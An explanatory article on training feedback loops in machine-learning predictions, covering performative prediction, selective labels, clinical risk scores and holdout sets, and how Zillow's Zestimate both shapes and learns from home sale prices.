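# Correcting feedback loops in machine-learning predictions: withheld predictions, reported uncertainty, platform incentives and regulation

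## What is a training feedback loop, and why do ordinary accuracy checks miss it?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Each past case has features, the facts available at the moment of prediction (a patient's age, a borrower's income), and an outcome, or label, that became known later (an emergency admission, a missed repayment). Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. A flexible enough model can memorise the cases it is trained on, so developers hold some back and test the model on those. Conditions change after launch, so developers retrain the model by fitting it again to newer cases.

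Ordinary accuracy checks assume that the outcomes would have been the same if nobody had made a prediction. This is true for rain forecasts but often false for predictions that people act on. A feedback loop occurs when a model's predictions affect outcomes that are later used to train or test the same model. Such loops arise in medicine, lending, policing, online recommendation and automated home-price estimates, which buyers and sellers may see before they agree on a price.

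*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the worry that predictions can change outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence events and still match them on average. Machine learning routinely repeats this process, because the outcomes one model influences become training data for the next.

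### One loop, step by step

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, describe a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The loop runs like this:

1. Analysts fit the score to records from before any score existed. Patients on a certain drug had more emergency admissions, so the drug raises a patient's score.
2. Doctors receive the scores and take high-scoring patients off the drug.
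3. Fewer of those patients need emergency care.
4. Analysts collect new records. Each one pairs the patient's features at the time of scoring, including "on the drug", with what happened afterwards.
5. The analysts refit the score. Being on the drug now goes with fewer admissions than before, and the new score understates the danger.

If the hospital then replaces the old score with the new one, doctors lose the warning that had been protecting their patients. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination, which makes the disease look rare, so someone who reads the new figures naively might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

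The analysts in this story correctly estimated the risk of admission among patients whose doctors had seen the old score, but then used the number as if it were the risk without any score. This is naive retraining, which means refitting a model on outcomes its own predictions influenced, without correcting for that influence. A case is exposed if the prediction could have affected its outcome, and unexposed otherwise. Once a hospital scores every patient, it has no unexposed cases left to learn from.

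### Changed outcomes and missing outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default can respond in two ways, and each damages the data differently. It can lend at a higher interest rate, but the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example. The bank can also refuse the loan, which leaves no repayment to record, so the prediction determines which outcomes are observed.

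Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only for the cases a decision let through. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which studied bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant, and judges do not release people at random. Medical researchers already knew the problem as verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients go on to the definitive examination, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts. In lending, research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

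Selective labels can make retraining fail even when predictions change nobody's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small example, adapted here to lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to group A and one in ten to group B, and the model has a single weight, which can raise B's score only by lowering A's. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the best weight would be zero, which gives everyone the same score and a loan. But if the lender starts from any positive weight, it accepts only group B, sees all of them repay, and retrains to the largest weight the model allows. The new model fits the accepted applicants better than the old one did, yet it still refuses group A, who are nine in ten of the good borrowers. The example is contrived, and real models have more than one weight,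 but it shows that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed to correct the problem.

The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) adopts a finer classification, with six types of loop. The bank's higher interest rate is an "outcome" loop, and its refusals are a "model" loop. In other types, the prediction changes the features, which are the model's inputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a family that buys books because a model of student success counts the books in the home.

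Some cases fit either description. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, considers a coma patient whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of this prediction, and the patient dies. The record shows a death that the prediction may have caused, but it doesn't show whether the patient could have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats the outcome for such patients as missing and uses experts' guesses about what continued treatment would have achieved.

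### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction brings about the outcome it forecasts, and a self-defeating one prevents it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical case of each in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

In the self-fulfilling case, a hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body and uses it only for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Under the rule, such patients go without the machine, and they die. When the model is retrained on records from the next five years, it gives them a 0% chance. If the machine had improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, the records would not show it, because none of them were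 treated with it.

In the self-defeating case, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the drop doesn't happen. The evaluation counts the prediction as a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate when treatment works better.

Mertens points out that a self-fulfilling prediction never produces an error signal, because it always comes true. A self-defeating prediction does produce one, which may lead a hospital to switch off an alert that was saving lives. Mertens also notes that the coma patient might have died anyway. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a prediction changed the outcome or only how it came about, so a wrong prognosis and a right one leave much the same record.

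### A score that settles on the wrong number

Repeated retraining can converge on stable predictions, and a model that has converged looks accurate. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, in a system that allocates treatment in proportion to the risk score. This patient's score might stabilize at 30%. That score leads to a milder intervention than the untreated risk calls for, and the patient's actual risk after the intervention is 30%, as predicted.

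A specific treatment rule makes the path visible. Suppose there are many such patients, that none would get treatment without a score, and that doctors treat a share of them equal to the score divided by 60%. A score of 50% then leads to treatment for 83% of them, and the group's average risk falls to 17%. Naive retraining adopts 17% as the next score, and so on:

| Version of the score | Score | Share treated | Risk observed afterwards | Stated error (points) | True error (points) |
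|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 83% | 17% | 33 | 0 |
| First retraining | 17% | 28% | 39% | 22 | 33 |
| Second retraining | 39% | 65% | 24% | 15 | 11 |
| Third retraining | 24% | 40% | 34% | 10 | 26 |
| Settled | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20 |

Stated error compares the prediction with the observed outcome. True error compares it with the outcome that would have followed without the model's influence, here 50%. The only version with no true error has the largest stated error in the table. Each retraining then reduces the stated error until it reaches zero, when the score is 20 percentage points too low. This harms patients, whose average risk rises from 17% under the original score to 30% under the settled one.

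The scores may also never settle. If doctors react more sharply, treating everyone once the score reaches 40% and proportionally fewer below that, the score starts at 50%, then alternates between 10% and 40% indefinitely. Liley and colleagues prove that naive retraining can make scores either converge to a point where they "predict their own effect" or alternate between two values. The researchers consider neither outcome desirable.

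### The mathematics of stable points

Performative prediction is the mathematical study of predictions that change the distribution of the data they are about. Perdomo and colleagues founded it in 2020 with one change to the usual notation. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and z for a case with its features and outcome. Ordinary theory draws z from a fixed distribution D. Performative prediction draws it from D(θ), the distribution that arises once people live with model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case, meaning a penalty for error, its performative risk is the average loss on the data it brings about:

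PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining takes the data produced under the current model θₜ and finds the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is much easier to check because it requires only the data the model itself produced. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would have performed under the conditions its own use would have created.

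A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how stable and optimal predictions differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody predicts anything, and publishing a prediction above 50% raises that chance by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. (The example also allows other numbers.) The stable prediction is 75%, because publishing it makes the coin land heads 75% of the time. The optimal prediction, measured by squared error, is about 83%. It overshoots the resulting frequency of 77%, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overshoot adds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the loss and the data's response, stable and optimal models lie close together. Even then, both can differ from how the coin behaves without a prediction, here 70% heads, which is the quantity Haidar-Wehbe and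 colleagues set out to estimate.

Retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε be the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters θ, β the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data change, and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges when that ratio is below 1. Above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that when the ratio is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm. In an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*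 (2026), no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A stable model can also be useless. Forecasters call a model calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 30%, the outcome occurs 30% of the time. Perdomo constructs a model that is calibrated in this way at every score and for every subgroup, but explains none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo writes that the model seems to be "just a great predictor" to anyone who looks only at data gathered under it.

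In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome for a case is s + b × (the deployed prediction), where s is the part the model cannot affect and b is the strength of the feedback. Plain retraining then settles at s / (1 − b) if b is between −1 and 1. (The patients in the table have s = 50% and b = −2/3, which gives 30%.) For stronger positive feedback, developers can make retraining converge by penalising large predictions or rescaling them after each round. When predictions influence outcomes through human judgement, the quantity corresponding to b is reliance, written α, which is the share of a change in the prediction that passes into people's valuations or decisions, from 0 to 1.

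In Hardt's main results, retraining recovers the ranking of cases by s but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for a video site that only needs to put better videos first, but a doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk needs the number. Even the ranking depends on b being equal for all cases, which will rarely be true in medicine because some patients have treatable conditions and others do not. For example, the score for the patient from the table settles at 30%, while the score for a patient whose risk is 40% and whom no treatment helps settles at 40%. The patient from the table therefore ranks lower despite being in greater danger.

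Hardt also shows how to use two successive retrainings to calculate b, and from it s. In the table, the score falls by 33 points and then rises by 22, a ratio of −2/3, which is enough to calculate the untreated 50%. The method fails, as Hardt notes, if the world or people's reactions change in the meantime, and such changes are the usual reason for retraining.

### Why a fresh test split does not help

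The standard safeguard is to set aside a random part of the new records, fit the model to the rest and check it on the part set aside. This catches memorisation but not a feedback loop, because doctors had seen the score for the patients in both parts. At the first retraining in the table, both the fitting and test records show a risk of 17%, so the test error is close to zero while the true error is 33 percentage points. A larger test set would not reveal this error, because it would only estimate the 17% more precisely.

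Testing on a later period works somewhat better, but it exposes the problem only while the score is still fluctuating, not once it has settled. Selective labels create the same difficulty, since a lender's test records contain only borrowers whom the lender accepted. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) makes the general point that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

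Observed accuracy can also mislead developers when they compare methods. Liley and colleagues prove that a better procedure for fitting a model can yield worse observed performance once interventions are under way, so a hospital might reject an improved score because it did worse in the hospital's own tests.

### When a harmful model keeps good marks

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn about monitoring in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They study discrimination, a model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

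In their motivating example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. In an invented cohort with 100 patients of each kind, 60 with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months when everyone is treated. If only 20 of the fast-growing group survive without radiotherapy, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the extra deaths make tumour growth a better predictor of survival.

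The formal result assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and that the mix of patients stays the same afterwards. It also assumes that treatment now depends on the model's prediction, which here rests on a single yes-or-no feature. Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital withdraws it from the group with the poor prognosis, the model does harm while its AUC stays the same or rises. This is true however accurate the model was on the historical records.

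Under these conditions, whether a rising AUC is good news depends on what doctors did before:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Practice before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
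| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Checking calibration can also mislead people monitoring a deployed model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then its use either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration, because its use changes the outcomes it predicted.

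An alarm triggered by falling accuracy may therefore go off for a model that helps patients and stay silent for one that harms them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead. They prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers the model over any before-and-after comparison, which other changes in care can distort. Their evidence is proof and simulation, with no patient data. In the simulations, some harmful models had a steady or rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, with gains of more than 0.1 in some cases. This shows that the danger is realistic, but the simulations don't measure how many deployed models are affected. The table is a poor tool for routine use because few hospitals start from treating everyone or no one.

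### Two meanings of "holdout"

Machine-learning practitioners often call their test split a holdout set. In research on feedback loops, the same term means a set of randomly chosen cases for which no prediction is shown or used. Liley and colleagues use both senses in one paper, referring to a "holdout test data set" in one place and a "hold-out" set in another.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients like those in the table, after the score has settled. Analysts can create a test split by leaving 2,000 records out when they fit the model. Doctors saw a score for all 2,000 of those patients, and the risk measured from their records is 30%. A holdout set is different because the hospital withholds the score for 2,000 patients picked at random, and the measured risk in that group is 50%. The hospital has to create the holdout set in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients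 who received a score and then went untreated can't replace it, since the score may be the reason doctors didn't treat them.

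## What happens when a price estimate learns from sales it has influenced?

An automated valuation model is a program that estimates a property's price from its features and recent sales. The best known in the United States produces the Zestimate, which the property website Zillow publishes for about 104 million homes. Zillow shows it directly under the asking price on the page, with a range of likely sale prices. A seller can look it up before setting the asking price, and a buyer before making an offer. The price they agree on then feeds into later estimates of that home and similar ones.

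The strength of this feedback is constant in Hardt's formula from the previous section, but it changes in the model of home sales in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023). In that model, people trust an estimate more when the platform reports a smaller error, and the reported error shrinks as people trust the estimate more.

### Mixing a private estimate with the algorithm's

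Buyers and sellers start with private estimates, which they form from agents' advice, neighbours' opinions and their own inspections. These estimates scatter around the home's value with variance σe². (Variance is the average squared error, and its square root gives the typical error in dollars.) People who then see the algorithm's price move part of the way towards it:

valuation = (1 − α) × private estimate + α × algorithm's price

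The weight α measures the seller's reliance on the estimate. If α is 0.2, a seller who privately thinks a home is worth $500,000 and sees an estimate of $520,000 will revise their valuation to $504,000.

Malik and Manzoor define a home's value as the average price it would fetch over many hypothetical sales with no algorithm in the market. Sale prices vary around that value by chance, but less than private estimates do, because sellers learn from the offers they receive. Under the simplest version of their assumptions, the variance of sale prices is one-sixth that of private estimates.

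This learning removes disagreement but can't remove an error that everyone shares. Malik and Manzoor give the example of a painting worth $100. Private valuations range over $100 ± 20, and after people have compared notes the painting sells for $100 ± 4. If an algorithm announces a price of $110 and everyone gives it half the weight in their own valuation, valuations move to $105 ± 10 and the sale price to $105 ± 2. The sale price is then more predictable, but it is centred $5 above what the painting is worth.

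The same shift distorts the platform's accuracy check. The algorithm was off by $10, but its price differs from the average sale price by only $5. In general, the sale price moves a share α of the way towards the algorithm's price, so the platform sees only 1 − α of its error. The random part of the sale price shrinks by the same factor, because people disagree less. Variance uses squared errors, so:

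stated variance = (1 − α)² × original measured variance

The original measured variance comes from the platform's tests of the algorithm before it published anything. In dollars, the stated error falls by exactly the share α. With 15% reliance, a platform would report a typical error 15% smaller than it measured before launch, even though the algorithm had not improved.

### How trust and stated error reinforce each other

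Someone with two independent estimates should give more weight to the one with the smaller error. Malik and Manzoor assume that people do this, and that they believe the platform's figure:

α = σe² / (σe² + stated variance)

In Malik and Manzoor's example, homes are worth about $1 million and people's private estimates are typically off by $10,000 (σe). The platform measures an error of $20,000 before launch, so the measured variance is 4σe². At launch, people's reliance on the platform's estimate is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The stated variance then falls to 0.8² × 4σe², or 2.56σe². People see the lower figure and raise their reliance to 0.28, which lowers the stated variance again. This continues until reliance settles at 0.5 and the stated variance at σe². The platform now reports a typical error of $10,000, but the true variance in the example is set at 3.5σe², an error of nearly $19,000.

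If the measured variance starts at 2σe² instead, reliance rises all the way to 1 and the stated error falls to zero. Everyone then trades at the algorithm's price, so every sale confirms it. The table follows both cases, and adds a less accurate algorithm for comparison:

| Round | Reliance, starting from 6.25σe² | Reliance, starting from 4σe² | Reliance, starting from 2σe² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
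| 2 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Settled | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Final stated variance | 4σe² | σe² | 0 |

Reliance settles when the stated error it produces leads people to choose the same reliance again. Combining the two formulas shows that α = 1 always meets this condition. Any other solution must satisfy:

original measured variance / σe² = 1 / (α(1 − α))

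α(1 − α) is at most one-quarter, so the right-hand side is at least 4. If the measured variance is less than four times σe², meaning that the algorithm's typical error is less than twice people's own, full reliance is the only possible outcome, so the accuracy figure ends up more misleading for a better algorithm.

Above the threshold there are two partial solutions, one on each side of 0.5. For a starting variance of 6.25σe² they are 0.2 and 0.8. Reliance that starts at zero rises to 0.2 and stays there. If something such as an advertising campaign pushed reliance above 0.8, the loop would then raise it to 1. At a starting variance of exactly 4σe², the two solutions merge at 0.5. Reliance can approach that value from below, but a slight push above it leads to full reliance. Malik and Manzoor's first example has exactly this starting variance, so a small change in the measured error can change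 the outcome. Had the platform measured an initial error of $19,900 instead of $20,000, reliance would eventually have risen to 1.

### Does the true error grow as well?

Malik and Manzoor also claim that the algorithm's true error is always larger when people rely on it, but this doesn't follow from their derivation as printed.

In the model, the algorithm sorts homes into groups and prices each home at the average of recent sales in its group. With N sales and Q groups, each average uses N/Q sales. The true error has three sources: demand may shift after the sales, homes in a group differ in ways the algorithm ignores, and an average of a few sales is noisy. Equation 14 gives the contribution of noisy sale prices as (1 − α)²δQσe²/N, where δ is the one-sixth mentioned above. Equation 15 rewrites this as its value at zero reliance *plus* α(2 − α)δQσe²/N. But (1 − α)² equals 1 − α(2 − α),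 so the extra term should be subtracted. Reliance makes sale prices less noisy, which makes their averages slightly more precise.

Correcting the sign doesn't prove the opposite claim either. Equation 14 omits a factor of 1/(1 − Qα²/N), which accounts for the error added when old errors pass through sale prices into the next estimates. With the factor restored, the true error can rise or fall. At full reliance, it ends higher than it began if the true variance started above σe²/6, as it did in both examples. The change is small, though. With 25 sales per group and reliance of 0.5, the true variance in the first example rises by less than 1%.

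The finding about stated error still holds after the correction. Before launch, the platform slightly overstates its error because it compares estimates with individual sale prices, and so counts random variation in those prices as the algorithm's error. In the example, a few percentage points of reliance are enough to make the stated error too low from then on. The correction barely changes the threshold of 4 because the mistaken term is so small.

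Malik and Manzoor go further in their abstract, warning that sale prices "can become entirely erratic" relative to what people would otherwise want to pay. The variance formula doesn't support this, because it treats the errors of homes in a group as independent, so that they mostly cancel in the average. But homes in a group share one estimate. If demand for all of them rises by 5%, the estimate is too low for all of them, and a share α of that error carries over into the next estimate. If such shifts keep occurring, the variance of the shared error settles at 1/(1 − α²) times its level without feedback, which is 1.02 times at a reliance of 0.15, 1.33 times at 0.5 and 5.3 times at 0.9. At full reliance it grows without limit, because sale prices only repeat old estimates and add no information about demand. This result would justify the warning for markets close to full reliance, but Malik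 and Manzoor do not derive it.

### When sellers lose

Even if the algorithm gets no worse, prices can. The variance of sale prices around a home's value has two parts:

sale price variance = δ(1 − α)²σe² + α² × true variance of the algorithm

The first part is leftover disagreement, which reliance reduces. The second is the shared error, which reliance adds to sale prices. Without an algorithm, sale prices in the $1 million example typically differ from the home's value by about $4,100. With reliance at 0.5, the typical difference is about $9,600. In the second example, where reliance reaches 1, it is nearly $14,000, because the sale price equals the algorithm's price.

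These errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so the model produces no market-wide bubble, though Malik and Manzoor allow that a small segment, such as mid-sized homes in one Austin neighbourhood, might stay overpriced for a while. Sellers gain on average because they spend less time and money finding out what buyers will pay. If waiting costs more than a trivial amount, a seller who cares only about the average outcome always does better by relying more on the estimate.

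The sellers who lose are those who dislike risk, presumably including many households with one home to sell. Malik and Manzoor compare full reliance on the algorithm to a "quick lottery". These sellers end up worse off than with no algorithm only if its error is large enough that the added risk outweighs the time saved, but small enough relative to private errors to fall below the threshold for full reliance. Both conditions can hold only if sellers are sufficiently averse to risk and lose little by waiting for a better offer.

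### How much do people rely on Zillow's estimate?

To measure reliance, Malik and Manzoor collected data on more than 750,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, in 25 snapshots between February 2019 and March 2020. When Zillow updates its algorithm, it sometimes recalculates past estimates. One Boston home's estimate for 1 January 2020 was $122,000 before an update and $148,000 after it. Malik and Manzoor treat such a gap as the error in the estimate that buyers and sellers saw at the time. They compared homes whose displayed estimate had been too high with similar homes whose estimate had been too low. The two groups' estimates differed by 14.2 percentage points and their sale prices by 2.2%, which implies a reliance of about 15%. Reliance was about 50% for the cheapest homes and about 10% for expensive ones. The comparison covers 2,414 sales, and it would be invalid if the updated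 algorithm had already learned from those sales.

A reliance of 15% is well short of collapse and lower than the model would suggest. Surveys that Malik and Manzoor cite, conducted before such algorithms existed, found errors of about 5% to 16% in people's own valuations. In March 2022, Zillow claimed a median error of 6.9% for homes not on the market. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the algorithm's error was less than twice people's own, which in the model leads to full reliance.

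People may give the estimate less weight than its stated error would justify, or never look at it. Malik and Manzoor model this by multiplying reliance by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which represents trust and adoption, so reliance can never exceed λ. With λ at 0.5 and a measured variance of 2σe², reliance settles at about 0.23 instead of 1, and the stated variance at about 60% of its original level. The platform still understates its error, but the stated error no longer collapses to zero. Sellers who understood the loop would also prevent the collapse by weighting the estimate according to its true error, though the stated error would remain too low.

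Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, found a much stronger influence on sellers. They tracked about 800,000 homes in the same three cities from March 2019 to March 2021, and used Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019 as natural experiments. For example, an update might change how much the algorithm adds for a second bathroom. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to change in the same way at the same moment, so if asking prices for two-bathroom homes then jump, the estimate is probably the cause. A 1% rise in the estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. With the asking price held constant, a 1% rise in the estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%.

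The first result is hard to reconcile with Malik and Manzoor's data, in which asking prices differed by only 1.4% between the two groups, an effect of about 0.1. The two effects differ by a factor of about seven, even though the studies cover the same cities and overlapping dates and both rely on algorithm updates. Malik and Manzoor's figure is probably too low if the gap between old and recalculated estimates is a poor measure of the error people saw. Fu and colleagues' figure could be too high if buyers' tastes shifted with the seasons between updates, and it falls to 0.579 when they keep only homes listed within about a month of an update. Their sale-price result is based on only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose prices, and it is not statistically significant without the June update.

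Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales between May 2017 and May 2019 and found that people relied more on the Zestimate when other information was harder to use, which fits the model's assumption that reliance rises with private uncertainty. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* found that sellers with an inflated Zestimate asked too much at first, then cut their asking prices by 2% on average and waited three days longer for a sale. They still sold for more than owners of similar homes with a Zestimate that was too low, so the market corrected only part of the error.

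The effect of prices on estimates is easier to establish than the reverse. Malik and Manzoor found that a 1% rise in the average sale price of comparable homes raised a home's Zestimate by between 0.66% and 0.83%. Since June 2019 the algorithm has also used a home's own asking price, as Zillow announced in *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*. A seller can therefore base the asking price on the Zestimate, and a buyer can then see a revised Zestimate based partly on that asking price. The use of asking prices helps explain why Zillow's claimed median error in March 2022 was 1.9% for homes on the market, against 6.9% for the rest.

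### Do errors spread or fade?

Fu and colleagues next tested whether an error could keep growing as it went around this loop. They simulated 10,000 similar homes, using the influences they had measured, and raised every estimate, by 20% on average. Asking prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weekly rounds. Each influence was less than one, so each step passed on only part of the error. When only some homes had errors, the positive and negative errors cancelled out in the averages the algorithm used for its next estimates.

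The simulation probably makes errors fade too quickly. A simulated sale price depends on the estimate but not directly on the asking price, so a seller who asks too much because of the Zestimate gets almost nothing extra. A 10% error in the estimate raises the simulated sale price by about 1%. In the real data, asking prices and sale prices moved almost one for one, partly because both reflect a home's quality. If inflated asking prices raised sale prices at that rate, the same error would raise the sale price by about 8%, and the error would still fade, but more slowly.

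Fu and colleagues looked for evidence in a real market by studying homes that were already listed when the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. These homes sold for unusually high prices relative to their asking prices in some postal districts, and unusually low ones in others. Fu and colleagues adjusted for the features of homes and districts, and treated the remaining differences as temporary shocks. If the loop amplified shocks, prices in the two sets of districts should have moved further apart.

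Homes listed in May and June sold for 4.7% more in the districts with a positive shock. The gap then narrowed, and for homes listed in November and December it was −2.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Asking prices followed a similar path. The evidence that the gap in the estimates themselves closed is weaker. Before listing, Zestimates still differed by 4.0% at the end of the year, compared with 5.6% at the start. This gap was no longer statistically significant, but the data could not rule out that much of it remained. The study also has no comparison market without a Zestimate, so it can't show whether shocks would have faded sooner without one.

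Zillow may limit the damage by removing some estimates. Fu and colleagues found that the company was more likely to remove a home's estimate when it had been far above or below the asking price. In a further simulation, hiding such estimates made prices return to normal faster. But if the accuracy figures leave out the hidden estimates, the algorithm could look more accurate than it is, since these are the estimates that differed most from asking prices.

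Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, dispute the idea that errors cancel. In their simulated city of about a million houses, sellers have more bargaining power than buyers, and each home sells for the higher of the algorithm's estimate and its informed owner's valuation. When the estimate is too high, the seller gets that price and the neighbours raise their expectations. When it is too low, the home sells for more than the estimate, and the algorithm raises the value it assigns to the location. Errors in both directions therefore push prices up, and larger errors push them up faster. The result depends on the assumption that no home sells below its estimate. The price cuts by sellers with inflated Zestimates suggest that real buyers often resist inflated prices, though they may resist less when homes are scarce.

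### Evidence that buyers and sellers benefit

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. It models how buyers and sellers decide when they are unsure what a home is worth, and fits the model to about 4,000 Pittsburgh homes listed between February and October 2019. Miller's summary from Carnegie Mellon University, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, reports that the Zestimate raised buyers' surplus (the difference between what a home is worth to them and what they pay) by 5.4% on average and sellers' profits by 4.2%. *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, gives 5.94% and 4.36%.

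Sellers who were surer of a home's value could hold out for a buyer who wanted it more. Poor neighbourhoods gained most because people there had been less certain to begin with, even though the Zestimate was less accurate there. INFORMS reports that only 44% of the homes that Zillow had undervalued brought their sellers a higher profit. The model leaves out bidding wars.

These results conflict less with Malik and Manzoor's than the titles suggest, since both models predict higher average profits for sellers. The Pittsburgh model assumes that the Zestimate's errors average out to zero, as do those of Malik and Manzoor's algorithm. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the harm comes when people trust the estimate more than its accuracy warrants. Sellers could have gained on average in 2019 even if the stated error was already too low, and the risk to individual sellers could still have grown if people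 later relied on the estimate more.

### Why errors can fade while overconfidence grows

Fu and colleagues' finding that shocks fade is mostly compatible with Malik and Manzoor's claim about reported accuracy, because individual mistakes fade in Malik and Manzoor's model too. Suppose reliance is 0.5 and the estimate for a group of similar homes is $10,000 too high. They sell for $5,000 too much, so the next estimate is $5,000 too high, and the one after that $2,500. But as old errors fade, shifting demand and new homes for sale produce new ones. At any moment the algorithm is typically off by nearly $19,000, as in the first example, while the platform reports a typical error of $10,000.

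The simulation by Fu and colleagues could not have detected this, because it keeps the Zestimate's influence fixed at 0.733 and 0.081 and nobody in it responds to a stated error. The two accounts conflict only at full reliance, where an error carries over in full from one round to the next. Fading shocks are therefore good evidence that these three cities had not reached full reliance by 2021, but they are not evidence that Zillow's stated error was correct.

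Direct evidence of overconfidence is limited. Malik and Manzoor note that after a major update in June 2021, the average width of Zillow's displayed ranges rose from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's price, even though the estimates had become more accurate. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor present this only as an anecdote, and Zillow could have widened the ranges for other reasons.

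The link from stated error to trust is also uncertain. Malik and Manzoor report that reliance varies with the width of the displayed range, but not by how much. Unless reliance responds strongly to the range, the loop would still lower the stated error once, but trust and stated error would not keep reinforcing each other. The model doesn't specify how long a round takes either, so it can't predict whether reliance would settle in years or decades.

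The model also treats private estimates as independent of the algorithm and correct on average, which probably makes it too optimistic. In practice, people base their estimates partly on what neighbouring homes sold for, and the algorithm has influenced those prices too. Someone who has never looked at a Zestimate may still pick up its errors from an agent's list of recent sales.

None of these studies compared the algorithm's error on exposed sales with its error on unexposed ones, which would measure the overconfidence directly. The homes whose estimates Zillow removed can't serve as the unexposed group, because Zillow tended to pick homes where the algorithm and the seller disagreed.

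## How does withholding some predictions give clean data, and how many must be withheld?

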